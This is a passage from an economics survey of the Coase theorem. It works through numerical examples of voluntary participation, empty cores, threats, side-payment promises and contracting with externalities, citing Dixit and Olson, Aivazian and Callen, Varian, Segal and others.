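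The result also depends on how fast the total cost grows with the group. Mailath and Postlewaite let it grow in proportion to the number of people, n. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, found that the threshold is growth in proportion to √n. If the cost grows more slowly than that, voluntary schemes can come close to efficiency, and if it grows faster, the chance of providing the good goes to zero. People will pay only to the extent that their own report might tip the decision, and the chance that it will is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so n people together pay an amount proportional to √n. For example, if 10,000 residents value a flood warning system at anything from 0 to 1 each, it is worth about 5,000 to them in total, but the most that any voluntary scheme can raise on average is about 23. Such a scheme might pay for a single siren, but not for Maskin's extra hives, because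 their cost rises in proportion to the number of growers.

Excluding people who don't pay helps even when one person's use leaves no less for others. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, showed that a fixed entrance fee is almost the best voluntary scheme in a large group when exclusion is possible. Suppose a park costs 0.2 per resident and residents' values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fee of about 0.28 covers the cost, 72 per cent of residents pay it, and the town gets 87 per cent of the possible surplus. The rest is lost because the fee turns away people whose visits would have added no cost, as with the toll on Bator's bridge. If the park cost 0.3 per resident, it would still be worth building, but no fee would raise enough to cover the cost.

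It also matters whether harm to one resident is independent of harm to the others. If pollution harms either most of a town or hardly anyone, residents can infer something about their neighbours from their own experience. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, found that large groups can then reach the efficient decision even if everyone has a veto. Suppose a plant is sure to run, that it does 1 of damage to each resident it harms, and that every share of harmed residents is equally likely. In a town of 100, a harmed resident would put the chance that everyone else is harmed at 2 per cent, and an unharmed resident would put it at only 0.02 per cent. The plant can promise 50 to each resident if all 100 report harm, and nothing otherwise. On average, the promise is worth about 1 to a harmed resident and about 0.01 to an unharmed resident who lies.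 But few people would accept a 2 per cent chance of money as compensation for smoke, and the plant would need someone to cover the rare enormous payout. Pesendorfer found that the plant would still sometimes run in a large town if its earnings had to cover the payments in every case.

Maskin suggests a more practical way to deal with correlated values. The contract can call for a sample of growers to report their values, with payments like those in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme that give them a reason to be honest. Their reports then show how many hives the whole group should have.

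The failure persists even when people do not know the odds precisely. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a firm that does not know how likely different values are and guards against the worst cases first. As the group grows and the cost per person stays the same, the firm has an appreciable chance of providing the good only when nearly everyone values it highly.

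Neeman's remedy is to change the entitlement. If the law sets permitted pollution at the right level between zero and the maximum, the compulsion needed for full efficiency shrinks rapidly as the town grows. With 100 residents in the plant example, a law that let the plant run would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This solution works, but it requires the legislature to know the average harm well enough to choose the level, and it leaves the residents little to bargain about.

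### Who chooses the contract

People may accept compulsion if they agree to it early enough. Before growers know their own θ, each expects to gain 1/16 from Maskin's contract, so all would vote for it. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, finds that people in this position would give up their veto if the provider served their interests, but would keep it if the provider wanted the surplus for itself. Both kinds of provider would choose the efficient quantity, but the selfish one would leave the public with none of the surplus. Beekeepers who controlled the contract could keep the same number of hives and raise the average payment from 3/8 to 7/16, which would take the growers' whole expected gain.

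Growers who controlled the contract would choose too few hives. They have to pay every beekeeper the same fee, so attracting one more hive means paying more for all the others. Their average gain is largest when only a sixth of beekeepers keep an extra hive, at a fee of 4/3. The growers then gain 1/12 each on average instead of 1/16, but joint surplus falls from 1/8 to 1/9. Five eighths of the growers would prefer this contract to Maskin's. The growers have plenty of market power as a group, though none individually, and they have to act as a group because the benefit is non-excludable.

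Maskin's result therefore depends on the stated assumption that the parties choose the contract with the largest joint surplus. Maskin considers this fairly safe for excludable effects because, as the number of people grows, any voluntary contract that cannot be changed in a way certain to benefit everyone comes close to the competitive market outcome. With non-excludable effects, many contracts meet these conditions, including some that give more weight to the interests of certain growers than to those of others. Maskin grants that the parties would need some reason to choose the one with the largest surplus, and suggests that institutions and traditions might provide it.

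## Parties who stay out and coalitions that break up

Maskin's growers had a reason not to sign because each was one of thousands, and nobody could observe how much any of them needed bees. The same difficulty can arise among three neighbours who know all of each other's costs and benefits. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier accounts of the theorem had missed part of what "voluntary" means. People are free to turn down an offer, but they are also free not to join the negotiations at all.

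### Who comes to the meeting

Their game has two stages. Each party first decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to attend a meeting. Those who attend then bargain without friction and do whatever is best for them as a group. Those who stay away pay nothing.

Suppose three households could build a flood bank that costs 1.5 and is worth 1 to each of them. If only one household joins the negotiation, it will not build, because it would pay 1.5 for a benefit of 1. If two join, they will build and pay 0.75 each. If all three join, they will build and pay 0.5 each.

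| Other households attending | Payoff from attending | Payoff from staying away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Full attendance is not a Nash equilibrium, since any one household could stay away and gain 1 instead of 0.5. In a symmetric equilibrium, each attends with the same probability, p. Attending then yields an expected

2p(1 − p) × 0.25 + p² × 0.5 = p/2,

and staying away yields p², the chance that both of the others come. A household is willing to leave the matter to chance only if the two are equal, so p = 1/2. At least two households then turn up half the time. The bank is worth 3 in all and costs half that, but they build it only every other time, and expected joint surplus is 0.75 instead of 1.5.

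Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, cites Dixit and Olson for the finding that the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the group grows. If six households would benefit from the same bank, it is worth 6, but each attends with a probability of only about 18 per cent, and the chance that it gets built drops to about 28 per cent.

The game also has efficient equilibria, in which exactly two of the three households attend. Neither of them would leave, because the other would not build the bank alone, and the third would not join, because it already has the bank for free. But every household would rather be the absent one, which gains 1, than one of the two that attend, which gain 0.25 each. Three identical households have no obvious way to settle who stays out.

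Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from very inefficient to fully efficient, but also that even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium. In the flood bank example, a small cost does the most harm in the symmetric case. If attending costs each household 0.04, the best symmetric equilibrium has p = 0.4, and the chance of building falls from 50 to 35 per cent. Above 0.0625, the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to stay at home. The equilibria in which exactly two households attend persist until attending costs 0.25.

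Dixit and Olson ended by outlining a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. In this example, it would be enough to bill every household 0.5 whenever those at the meeting decide to build. A household would then save nothing by staying away, much as Maskin's fee removed the growers' reason not to sign.

### The cable to the island

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, devised an example that avoids two easy objections a defender of Coase could make to the flood bank example. The first is that property rights are incomplete, because nobody can exclude a household from the bank's benefits. The second is that the parties should be able to coordinate on one of the efficient equilibria.

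Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The good cable yields a joint surplus of 16 and the poor one 15, so the families should buy the good one and gain 8 each. Whoever buys a cable can refuse to connect the other family.

Suppose one family firmly refuses to discuss the purchase, knowing that it can negotiate for a connection later. Once the cable is in place, connecting that family costs nothing, and the two families split the value of the connection equally. The buyer therefore gets its own benefit plus half of the other family's. The good cable costs 7 more than the poor one and brings the buyer only 4 + 2 = 6 more, so the buyer chooses the poor cable and ends up with 5. The family that refused gets 10, more than the 8 it would have got from the efficient agreement.

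No equilibrium guarantees the efficient result. In two of them, one family buys a poor cable and the other joins later. In the third, each family takes part in the purchase with a probability of 5/7. They then buy the good cable about half the time and no cable 8 per cent of the time. With the poor cable, the loss is only 1 out of 16, but it arises even with just two parties, complete information and an excludable good.

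Coase's examples could not have revealed this problem because, as Ellingsen and Paltseva point out, they all concerned harm between two parties, where neither could free-ride. Meade's beekeeper and apple grower would also both negotiate, because neither can supply what the other does. A party gains by staying out when another's contribution can replace its own, as one family's money can replace the other's in buying a cable.

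Paltseva and Ellingsen's later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, gives a more favourable result for pairs. In this model, two parties reach an efficient outcome whether or not they are free to skip the negotiations. If one stays away, the other has nobody to contract with, so there is no agreement for the absent party to take advantage of. On the island, by contrast, the absent family could make its contract afterwards.

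With more than two parties and voluntary participation, the later model has cases in which every equilibrium is inefficient, even leaving aside those in which people merely fail to sign something that would help them all. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) repeats one of its examples. Four people have equal sums of money, say 10 each, and every unit that anyone puts into a public good yields 0.4 to each of the four. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 16. If one person stays out, the other three still gain by contributing, and end up with 12 each while the outsider has 22. Two people alone would not contribute, because each unit would return only 0.8 to the pair. Exactly three therefore sign, and the total is 58 instead of 64. The fourth person's contribution would have raised the total, whereas the flood bank needed only two households' money,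 so nothing was lost when the third stayed out.

Paltseva and Ellingsen propose changing what people own. The problem arises because each person owns their own actions and can go on as before while the others restrain themselves. Suppose four families each own a strip of forest, and felling trees on any strip causes flooding on all of them. A family that skips the meeting can keep felling, but not if the four own the whole forest jointly. Collective ownership may therefore be more efficient than individual ownership, although joint owners who all have a veto would face the difficulties that Rob, and Mailath and Postlewaite, found when each person's costs and benefits are private information.

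### Meeting again

The three contributors and the outsider have a reason to talk again, because their total is 58 and could be 64. If they split the extra 6 equally, the outsider would have 23.5 and the others 13.5 each. This would be efficient, but it would also make staying out even more attractive.

Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, argued that the other three would anticipate this. Each can expect 13.5 if they sign without the fourth person, and 16 if they refuse to sign until everyone is present. As long as the talks are unlikely to end first, they do better to wait, and the fourth person then gains nothing by staying away. Okada proved that when the chance of talks ending after any round is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everybody joins at once. Under somewhat stronger conditions, and leaving aside the case where nobody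 ever attends, a group that starts incomplete grows until it includes everyone, unless the talks end first.

The same reasoning applies to the flood bank. If two households turn up, each gains 0.25 by building now or 0.5 by building later with all three. Waiting is better if they expect the third to come next time and the chance of another meeting is more than one half.

In Okada's model, an absent party can reconsider in every round, but members cannot leave and rival groups cannot form. Ellingsen and Paltseva assume instead that people can commit not to hear or answer offers for as long as they like, and report that their result still holds with extra rounds of bargaining. So the disagreement is largely about who can hold out longer. A household that leaves for the summer and cannot be reached until the others have built the bank is in a much stronger position than one that has to refuse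 an invitation every week.

### Agreements that no group wants to leave

Even when all the parties join the negotiation, some may leave as a group. The *core* is the set of divisions of the joint surplus that no group of parties can improve on by acting separately.

Suppose three firms gain nothing separately and 5 if they all cooperate. If any two could gain 3 without the third, an equal division of the 5 would be in the core, because each pair would already receive 3.33. If any two could gain 4, however, every pair would have to receive at least 4. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 12, which counts each firm twice, so the firms would need at least 6 between them, and they have only 5. Whatever division they choose, two of them can do better on their own, so the core is empty.

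Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, showed how a harmful externality can have this effect. In their game, each player has a bag of garbage and must dump it in someone's garden, and each bag does one unit of damage to the garden's owner. As Nakayama describes the game, nobody can stop the others from dumping in his garden.

With two players, each dumps a bag in the other's garden and loses 1, and neither can do better alone. With three, any two can agree to put both their bags in the third player's garden. The third can dump only one bag on them, so the pair loses 1 in total. An agreement among all three can therefore last only if no pair loses more than 1. The losses of the three possible pairs would then add up to at most 3, and since this sum counts every player twice, the three players together could lose at most 1.5. But three bags cause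 a total loss of 3 wherever they land, so no such agreement exists and the core is empty.

Agreements in this game are unstable, but the instability wastes nothing because the total damage is always 3. Instability can cause a loss only if there is a better way to get rid of the garbage. Suppose the players could burn each bag at a cost of 0.6. Burning all three would reduce the total loss from 3 to 1.8, but however they divided the 1.8, some pair would bear at least 1.2, and that pair would rather dump its bags on the third player and lose 1. At a cost of 0.4 per bag, an equal division leaves every pair with a loss of 0.8, so the agreement to burn everything is stable.

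The outcome also depends on the entitlement. If the law let every player keep other people's garbage out, nobody could profit by joining a pair against the third, and each would burn their own bag at either cost. Nakayama studied a related version of the game in which any group can pay to keep outsiders' garbage out. Games like these, with harmful externalities, were not typical of the field. Shubik and Wooders (1983) remarked in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies* that most work on cores with externalities had dealt only with beneficial ones.

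### Two factories and a laundry

In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen applied the core directly to the Coase theorem. In their example, factories A and B make smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. The firms know all the figures, and negotiating is free. If the factories are allowed to pollute, the three firms can earn the following profits in dollars.

| Agreement | Its members earn | The firm left out earns | Total |
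|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 35,000 |
| A and B work together | 15,000 | C: 24,000 | 39,000 |
| C pays A to close | 31,000 | B: 8,000 | 39,000 |
| C pays B to close | 36,000 | A: 3,000 | 39,000 |
| C pays both to close | 40,000 | | 40,000 |

Without an agreement, A earns 3,000, B earns 8,000 and C earns 24,000. Closing both factories is efficient. Let x_A, x_B and x_C be the firms' shares of the 40,000. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, write out the conditions for a stable agreement, which include one for each pair:

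x_A + x_B ≥ 15,000, x_A + x_C ≥ 31,000, x_B + x_C ≥ 36,000.

Adding these and dividing by 2 gives

x_A + x_B + x_C ≥ 41,000,

which is 1,000 more than the firms have. Compared with what the firms earn separately, each pair can gain 4,000 and all three together can gain 5,000, so this is the earlier example of an empty core in thousands of dollars.

Suppose the three agree that A gets 4,750, B 9,750 and C 25,500. B and C then have 35,250 between them but could have 36,000 without A, so they drop A and take, say, 10,000 and 26,000. A falls back to 3,000. A and B now have 13,000 between them but could have 15,000 by working together, so B deserts C. C, the laundry, falls to 24,000 and can tempt A away from B. Aivazian and Callen concluded that such "endless recontracting" would follow even though bargaining cost nothing.

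If the laundry has the right to clean air, a stable agreement exists. The factories cannot operate without its permission, and together they can earn at most 15,000, which is less than the 16,000 of damage they would do. So they cannot offer enough to buy permission, and the laundry keeps the whole 40,000. Whether a stable agreement exists therefore depends on who holds the right, which contradicts the invariance claim and possibly the efficiency claim too.

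The core is empty because of a second externality. Besides harming the laundry, the factories help each other, since they earn 4,000 more together than apart. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, lowered their joint profit from 15,000 to 12,000 and found that the core was no longer empty. With shares of 4,000, 8,000 and 28,000, for instance, no pair can do better on its own. The same is possible for any joint profit up to 13,000.

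Robson also calculated that the core is non-empty five times out of six if each pair's gain is equally likely to be any fraction of the gain available to all three. This shows that the example requires large gains to pairs. It doesn't show how often the core is non-empty in actual disputes, where pairs' gains may well be large.

### Coase's reply

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, a comment published in 1981 alongside the article of the same name, Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He followed the cycle of two-party deals through six rounds, splitting each gain equally. The firms' average profits soon settled at about 4,333 for A, 9,333 for B and 25,333 for C. All three firms would know that they would be better off with the original division of the 40,000.

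Coase also thought contracts that either side could abandon at will were peculiar, since ordinary contracts last for a stated time and penalise anyone who breaks them. He proposed that each factory pay the laundry 10,000 if the factory reopened, and that the laundry pay 20,000 to any firm it excluded by making a deal with the other. B and C would gain only 750 by dropping A, so the penalty would easily stop them.

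Penalties protect an agreement once all three firms have signed it, but the firms may not start with a three-way agreement. B and C could first sign a binding contract that gives B 10,000 and C 26,000. They would still have a reason to bring in A, since closing A's factory would add 1,000 to the three firms' total, and all three could agree to replace the contract. The result would be efficient, but A's share would be much smaller than if A had been included from the start.

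Guzzini and Palestrini reached a similar result without penalty clauses. They assumed that firms can break contracts, but that doing so damages their reputation and makes their later agreements more expensive. If this cost is high enough, a two-party agreement leads to a three-party one, which then lasts. They added that firms that start with no agreement might still fail to reach the efficient one.

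Ellingsen and Paltseva gave a shorter answer to Aivazian and Callen, writing that "a non-prediction is different from a failure prediction". They are right, because an empty core means that for every proposal, some group can do better, but we cannot infer from this what people will do. They may keep renegotiating, settle for 39,000, or sign the efficient contract because they are tired of talking. Aivazian and Callen did refute the idea that free bargaining must lead to efficiency because nobody would leave an efficient agreement.

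### Can friction hold a group together?

Coase ended his reply by repeating that a world without transaction costs is worth studying only as a step towards the real one. Guzzini and Palestrini read this as suggesting that transaction costs would make the empty core less of a problem. Aivazian and Callen answered in 2003 that these costs could make the problem worse. In their model, an agreement among x parties costs x^k, with k greater than 1, so each additional party adds more to the cost than the one before.

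The table shows several cost patterns for the two factories and the laundry. A stable agreement exists only if three times a pair's gain is no more than twice the gain of all three firms.

| Cost of a two-party agreement | Cost of a three-party agreement | Three times a pair's gain | Twice the gain of all three | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 10,000 | Empty |
| 400 | 900 | 10,800 | 8,200 | Empty |
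| 200 | 300 | 11,400 | 9,400 | Empty |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Not empty |

The second row follows Aivazian and Callen's pattern with k = 2, and the shortfall grows from 2,000 to 2,600. When every party adds the same cost, as in the third row, the shortfall does not change. In the last row, any agreement costs the same however many firms sign it, as with a lawyer's flat fee, which removes the pairs' advantage. Robson proved more generally that some set of costs will always repair an empty core in a three-party dispute. But the stable agreement in the last row is worth only 38,000 to the firms after costs, less than the 39,000 they would earn from any of the unstable two-party deals if bargaining were free.

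By the list in Coase's 1960 article (finding the other parties, negotiating and enforcing), an empty core is not a transaction cost, because the core would be empty even if all these steps were free. The endless renegotiation that follows does take time, and the opportunity may lose its value while the parties argue, but the empty core causes this delay. Calling it a transaction cost anyway would save the efficiency claim by making it a tautology again. Cheaper lawyers reduce ordinary transaction costs, but they would not help the laundry, which needs a contract that its partners cannot leave or a different entitlement.

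### When outsiders gain from other people's coalitions

In the garbage game, anyone left out does very badly, so everyone wants to join a coalition and the difficulty is holding one together. With the flood bank, the household left out does best. Maskin studied this second case in his 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society, *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*. In theories of the core, each group usually has a single value, whatever the other parties do. Maskin instead let a group's payoff depend on which coalitions the others form, and argued that a coalition of everybody may not form if outsiders benefit from the coalitions of others.

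This example is adapted from Okada's 2022 article, with the amounts multiplied by ten. Ann, Ben and Cara each have 10, and every unit that anyone contributes to a public good yields 0.6 to each of them. If all three contribute everything, they end up with 18 each, or 54 in total. If only two do, those two end up with 12 each and the outsider has 22. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. Since each could get 22 by being the only outsider, giving all three that much would take 66, which is more than the 54 they produce together.

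In Maskin's procedure, players arrive one at a time and the coalitions already there bid for each newcomer. Suppose Ann and Ben meet before Cara arrives. If they form a coalition, Cara can get 22 by staying out, so they must offer her at least 22, which leaves them at most 32 of the 54 that all three would produce together. If they stay separate, one of them, say Ben, can form a coalition with Cara later. Cara would get only 10 if no coalition formed, so Ben can offer her 10 and keep 14 of the pair's 24, while Ann stays out and gets 22. Ann and Ben then have 36 between them, which is more than 32. They therefore stay separate, and the three players get a total of 46 instead of 54.

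Ann and Ben have no private information and can enforce contracts without trouble, but they stay apart because a coalition between them would put Cara in the best position. This outcome depends on the three not reopening the talks. They could still share another 8, and Okada's model, in which the parties meet repeatedly, would let them do so.

Maskin criticized both theories in the title of a 2004 lecture, *What's Wrong with Cooperative Game Theory (and the Coase Theorem)?* Some of the formal results in the 2003 address turned out to hold only for small groups. De Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, constructed a four-player example in which no outsider gains from other people's coalitions, yet the only solution under Maskin's procedure is inefficient, so benefits to outsiders are not the only source of inefficiency once there are four parties. But de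 Clippel and Serrano supported the broader claim that externalities between coalitions can be crucial in causing inefficiency.

Bloch and Gomes found in *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004) that efficiency in bargaining depends greatly on what a party can get by walking away. If a party would get the same amount whatever the others do, the parties can reach an efficient agreement. If the amount depends on what the others do, as Ann's 22 depends on Ben and Cara contributing, there may be no efficient equilibrium in which people respond only to the current state of the talks and not to how they got there. Okada also studies this kind of equilibrium.

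## Threats and schemes of side payments

What people would get without an agreement affects how much they can demand in one, so they have a reason to change that outcome before the talks begin. A cattle-raiser, for example, might enlarge the herd to raise the price of reducing it. Coase saw that a farmer could do something similar when the cattle-raiser is liable for damage. Suppose a strip of land costs $11 to cultivate and would yield $10 of crops, all of which the cattle would trample on their way to a brook. Nobody would normally plant it, but if the farmer does, he loses $1 after compensation and the cattle-raiser loses $10, so the cattle-raiser will pay him to leave the strip empty.

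Coase thought such moves had no effect in the long run. Any payment for the strip would not depend on the size of the herd, so it would change who gets the money but not the number of cattle.

### Making more smoke for a bigger payment

The factory example gives some support to this view. The owner gains 12q − q² from q units of output, the neighbour loses 4q, and the law allows the smoke. Suppose the two split the gains from a deal equally, and the owner can commit to producing s units if the talks fail. The owner then ends up with half the joint surplus of 16, plus half the difference between the two no-deal payoffs:

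8 + ½(12s − s² + 4s) = 8 + 8s − s²/2.

The neighbour's loss, 4s, appears here with a plus sign because hurting the neighbour strengthens the owner's bargaining position. The owner's best threat is s = 8, although the most profitable output without a deal is 6. The neighbour then pays 8 instead of 6 for the cut to 4 units. Output and joint surplus are unchanged, as Coase claimed.

Critics object that threats use up resources. The neighbour may not believe a threat to produce 8 units, since the owner would earn 32 from 8 and 36 from 6. The owner may have to start producing 8 to convince the neighbour. If the payoffs are yearly amounts, joint surplus is 12 a year at 6 units and zero at 8, so each month at 8 units wastes 1. The owner might also buy extra machinery that nobody intends to use after the deal.

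The critics also object that payments attract newcomers. Suppose a similar factory would cost 37 a year to keep open, on top of the costs already counted. Nobody would build it for its output alone, which would bring in at most 36. But an owner who expects the neighbour to pay 6 for a cut to 4 units would expect to receive 32 + 6 = 38, and so builds it. Joint surplus is then 16 − 37 = −21, compared with zero if the site stays empty. The owner doesn't need to make a threat, only to behave like any other factory owner and wait for an offer.

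The neighbour could prevent this only by reaching agreements with everyone who might build a factory, which would be hard even if each agreement were cheap. Giving the neighbour the right to clean air would solve this problem, but people might then move in next to factories to collect compensation, like the farmer who plants the strip. Coase's conclusion therefore holds for a fixed set of parties who settle quickly, but it does not extend to how many factories or neighbours there will be.

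### Two prices for the same smoke

Open bargaining leaves room for threats because it has no rules about who may propose what. In 1994, the economist Hal Varian published a set of rules called the *compensation mechanism*. It is meant for a government that does not know how much harm the smoke does but can call on two parties who do.

The owner and the neighbour each name a price per unit of smoke at the same time. Call the owner's price p₁ and the neighbour's p₂. The owner pays a tax at the neighbour's price, and the neighbour receives compensation at the owner's price. The owner also pays a penalty if the two prices differ. After seeing both prices, the owner chooses output. The payoffs are

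owner: 12q − q² − p₂q − (p₁ − p₂)²

neighbour: p₁q − 4q.

We can find the equilibrium by working backward from the last step, the owner's choice of output. Facing a tax of p₂, the owner produces q = 6 − p₂/2. The price the owner names, p₁, affects the owner's payoff only through the penalty, so the owner tries to match p₂. The neighbour cannot change the compensation rate, but can change output by naming a higher or lower tax.

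| Price the owner names | Neighbour's gain per unit | Neighbour's best price | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Any price | Depends on the price |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

If the owner names 5, the neighbour profits from every unit and names 0 to get as many as possible. The owner would then rather have named 0. If the owner names 3, the neighbour names 12 to stop production, and the owner would rather have named 12. Both want to keep their numbers only when both name 4. The result for the owner is then the same as under a corrective tax of 4, but the neighbour receives compensation that exactly covers the damage.

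At a price of 4, the neighbour breaks even on every unit and has no reason to name 4 rather than 5. This weakness comes from assuming that every unit does the same harm. If q units did q²/2 of harm, a neighbour who received 4 per unit would gain most when output was exactly 4, and would have to name 4 to get that output.

The mechanism requires the parties to know each other's payoffs. To match the neighbour's price, an owner has to predict it, which requires knowing the harm. If the owner misjudges the harm and the neighbour anticipates the mistake, the factory produces 6 units when the owner thinks the harm is 5 per unit, and none when the owner thinks it is 3. The requirement is easier to meet in a group that adopts the rules in advance for disputes whose details its members, but not an outside judge, will know when they arise.

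Repetition can replace some of this knowledge. Suppose that each month the owner copies the neighbour's last price, and the neighbour changes its own price by half the difference between the harm per unit and the compensation it has just received. Neither needs to know anything about the other's business. If both prices start at zero, the neighbour's price goes to 2, 4, 5, 5, 4.5, 4 and 3.75 before settling at 4.

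An owner with the right to pollute would not volunteer for the mechanism, because it leaves the owner with 16 instead of 36. A fixed payment between 20 and 24 from the neighbour would make both willing to take part. Because the payment is fixed, it would not change what either does next.

The two might also cheat the government together. If the owner names 3 and the neighbour 0, the factory produces 6 units and pays no tax. The neighbour collects 18 and the owner pays a penalty of 9. Together they end up with 21 instead of 16, and the treasury loses 9. A penalty of 6 for each unit of difference between the prices would remove the gain. If a third party also knows the harm, that party can name the price the other two use, and the accounts balance without any penalty.

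### Promises that depend on what people do

Varian's rules limit what the parties may promise. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) asked what happens when people write their own promises, in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. In their model, each player publicly commits, before the game is played, to payments that may depend on what everyone does. The model assumes that courts enforce the promises, nobody has private information, and writing a contract costs nothing. An example of such a promise is a donor's offer to match other people's gifts to a radio station.

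Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma about a public good. Ann and Ben can each contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. But the dominant strategy for both is not to contribute.

Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.5 for contributing. Contributing is then the better choice for both, whatever the other does, but Ann can gain by making a different promise. She promises to give Ben's 2.5 back to him if she contributes, and to pay him 1.1 if he alone contributes. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

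| Who contributes | No promises | Each promises 2.5 | Ann's new promise, Ben's old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann only | −1, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, 4 |
| Ben only | 4, −1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Ann's promise to return Ben's money cancels his promise, so she is free not to contribute. Ben knows this, and the 1.1 is just enough to make contributing alone worthwhile for him. Ann gets 2.9 instead of 2, and joint surplus falls from 4 to 3.

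Ann can do this to any definite promise Ben makes, and he can do the same to hers. Each can therefore secure almost 3, but they never have more than 4 to share. So there is no pair of definite promises that both would want to keep, and in particular none that leads both to contribute. The Coasean argument fails here because each player uses promises to steer the other's behaviour rather than to maximise the total.

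If payments could depend only on what the recipient does, Ann could not cancel Ben's promise with a refund, because the refund would depend on her own action. Promises of 2 each could then lead both to contribute. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the more favourable results of Varian and others to such restrictions. Ann's refund also works only because Ben cannot refuse it. If he could, his promise would stand, Ann would contribute, and Ben could do nothing and get 1.5 instead of 0.1.

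Promises can even lead to an inefficient outcome in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Players can commit themselves to an aggressive move by promising a large payment if they don't make it, which forces the others to adapt.

With three or more players, Jackson and Wilkie found that promises can support efficient outcomes, although inefficient equilibria may remain. A third person matters because Ben can promise to pay Cara 10 if he contributes while Ann does not. To get Ben to contribute alone, Ann would have to cover this 10 as well as the 1.1, which is far more than his contribution is worth to her. If Ben had promised the 10 to Ann instead, she could have given it back to him at no cost to herself.

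According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who take turns making offers can keep some efficient equilibria that would break down if they made their offers simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that where free contracting fails, we should expect other institutions to develop, such as limits on the promises people may make or third parties who hold a deposit.

### Contracts that harm people who do not sign

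Sometimes one party writes all the contracts. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied a "principal" who makes offers to many "agents", each of whom cares what the others sign. If the offers are public, the principal has to give each agent as much as that agent would get by refusing while everyone else accepts. The principal's profit is therefore

joint surplus − the sum of what each agent would get by refusing alone.

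If the second term does not depend on the contracts, the principal maximises joint surplus. If it does, the principal will sacrifice some joint surplus to make refusal less attractive.

In one of Segal's applications, a seller wants to keep out a rival. Suppose the seller has three customers and earns 6 from each. A cheaper rival will enter if at least two of them are free to buy from it. Each customer would then gain 8, and the seller would earn nothing. The seller asks all three to sign contracts promising not to buy from the rival. A customer who expects the other two to sign loses nothing by signing, because one free customer is not enough to attract the rival. All three therefore sign for almost no payment. The seller earns 18, the customers miss out on a total of 24, and the joint surplus of the four falls from 24 to 18.

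Segal assumes that the agents coordinate on the equilibrium the principal prefers. In this example, the seller could keep the rival away even if the customers expected each other to refuse. It could pay two of them slightly more than 8 each, which they would accept whatever the others did, and still keep almost 2 of its 18.

The principal generally makes too many contracts when contracts with others harm those who refuse, as here, and too few when they help those who refuse. The provider of a public good therefore supplies too little of it if people can enjoy it without signing. If the provider can exclude them, those who refuse get nothing and the problem disappears. The conclusions about too many or too few contracts require that joint surplus depend only on the total amount of trade and that all the agents trade in the same units.

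Secret offers cause a different problem. Suppose a supplier with no costs sells to two shops, and the retail price is 12 minus the total number of units. The three firms' combined profit is highest, at 36, when each shop takes 3 units. But once the first shop has bought 3, the supplier and the second shop would jointly earn the most by trading 4.5 units, which lowers the price the first shop can charge. The first shop expects this, so it will pay less for its 3 units. In equilibrium each shop takes 4 units, and the firms earn only 32 in total. The shops' customers benefit from the lower price, but Segal's measure of efficiency excludes them.

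Segal also considered a principal who can make each contract depend on who else signs. The principal then does best by offering everyone an efficient outcome and threatening the harshest possible treatment for anyone who refuses. The threat maximises the principal's share without reducing the total. This scheme is less plausible in a large group, because the whole plan must change if a single person refuses. If each acceptance has a small chance of getting lost in the post, a very large group will almost always have some missing replies. The principal can then no longer make each agent's answer decisive, and the inefficiency returns.

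### Paying to keep a weapon unsold

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, applied this kind of threat to the sale of a single object when each buyer fears that another will get it. They open with the case of Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States provided $350 million towards dismantling them, $350 million in economic aid and another $200 million. Observers thought Russia had cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

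Suppose a seller has one weapon and three possible buyers. The table shows what each buyer would gain from owning it and what the others would lose.

| New owner | Owner's gain | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | 4 | 6 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 7 | – | 3 | −6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | – | −6 |

Any sale reduces joint surplus, so the seller should keep the weapon. The seller asks A, B and C to pay for that outcome and announces that if one of them refuses, the weapon will go to the rival that the refuser fears most. By refusing, A would lose 7, B would lose 5 and C would lose 6, so each will pay almost that much. The seller collects nearly 18 without selling anything. Without this threat, the seller could have earned at most 5, by selling the weapon to A at its full value to A.

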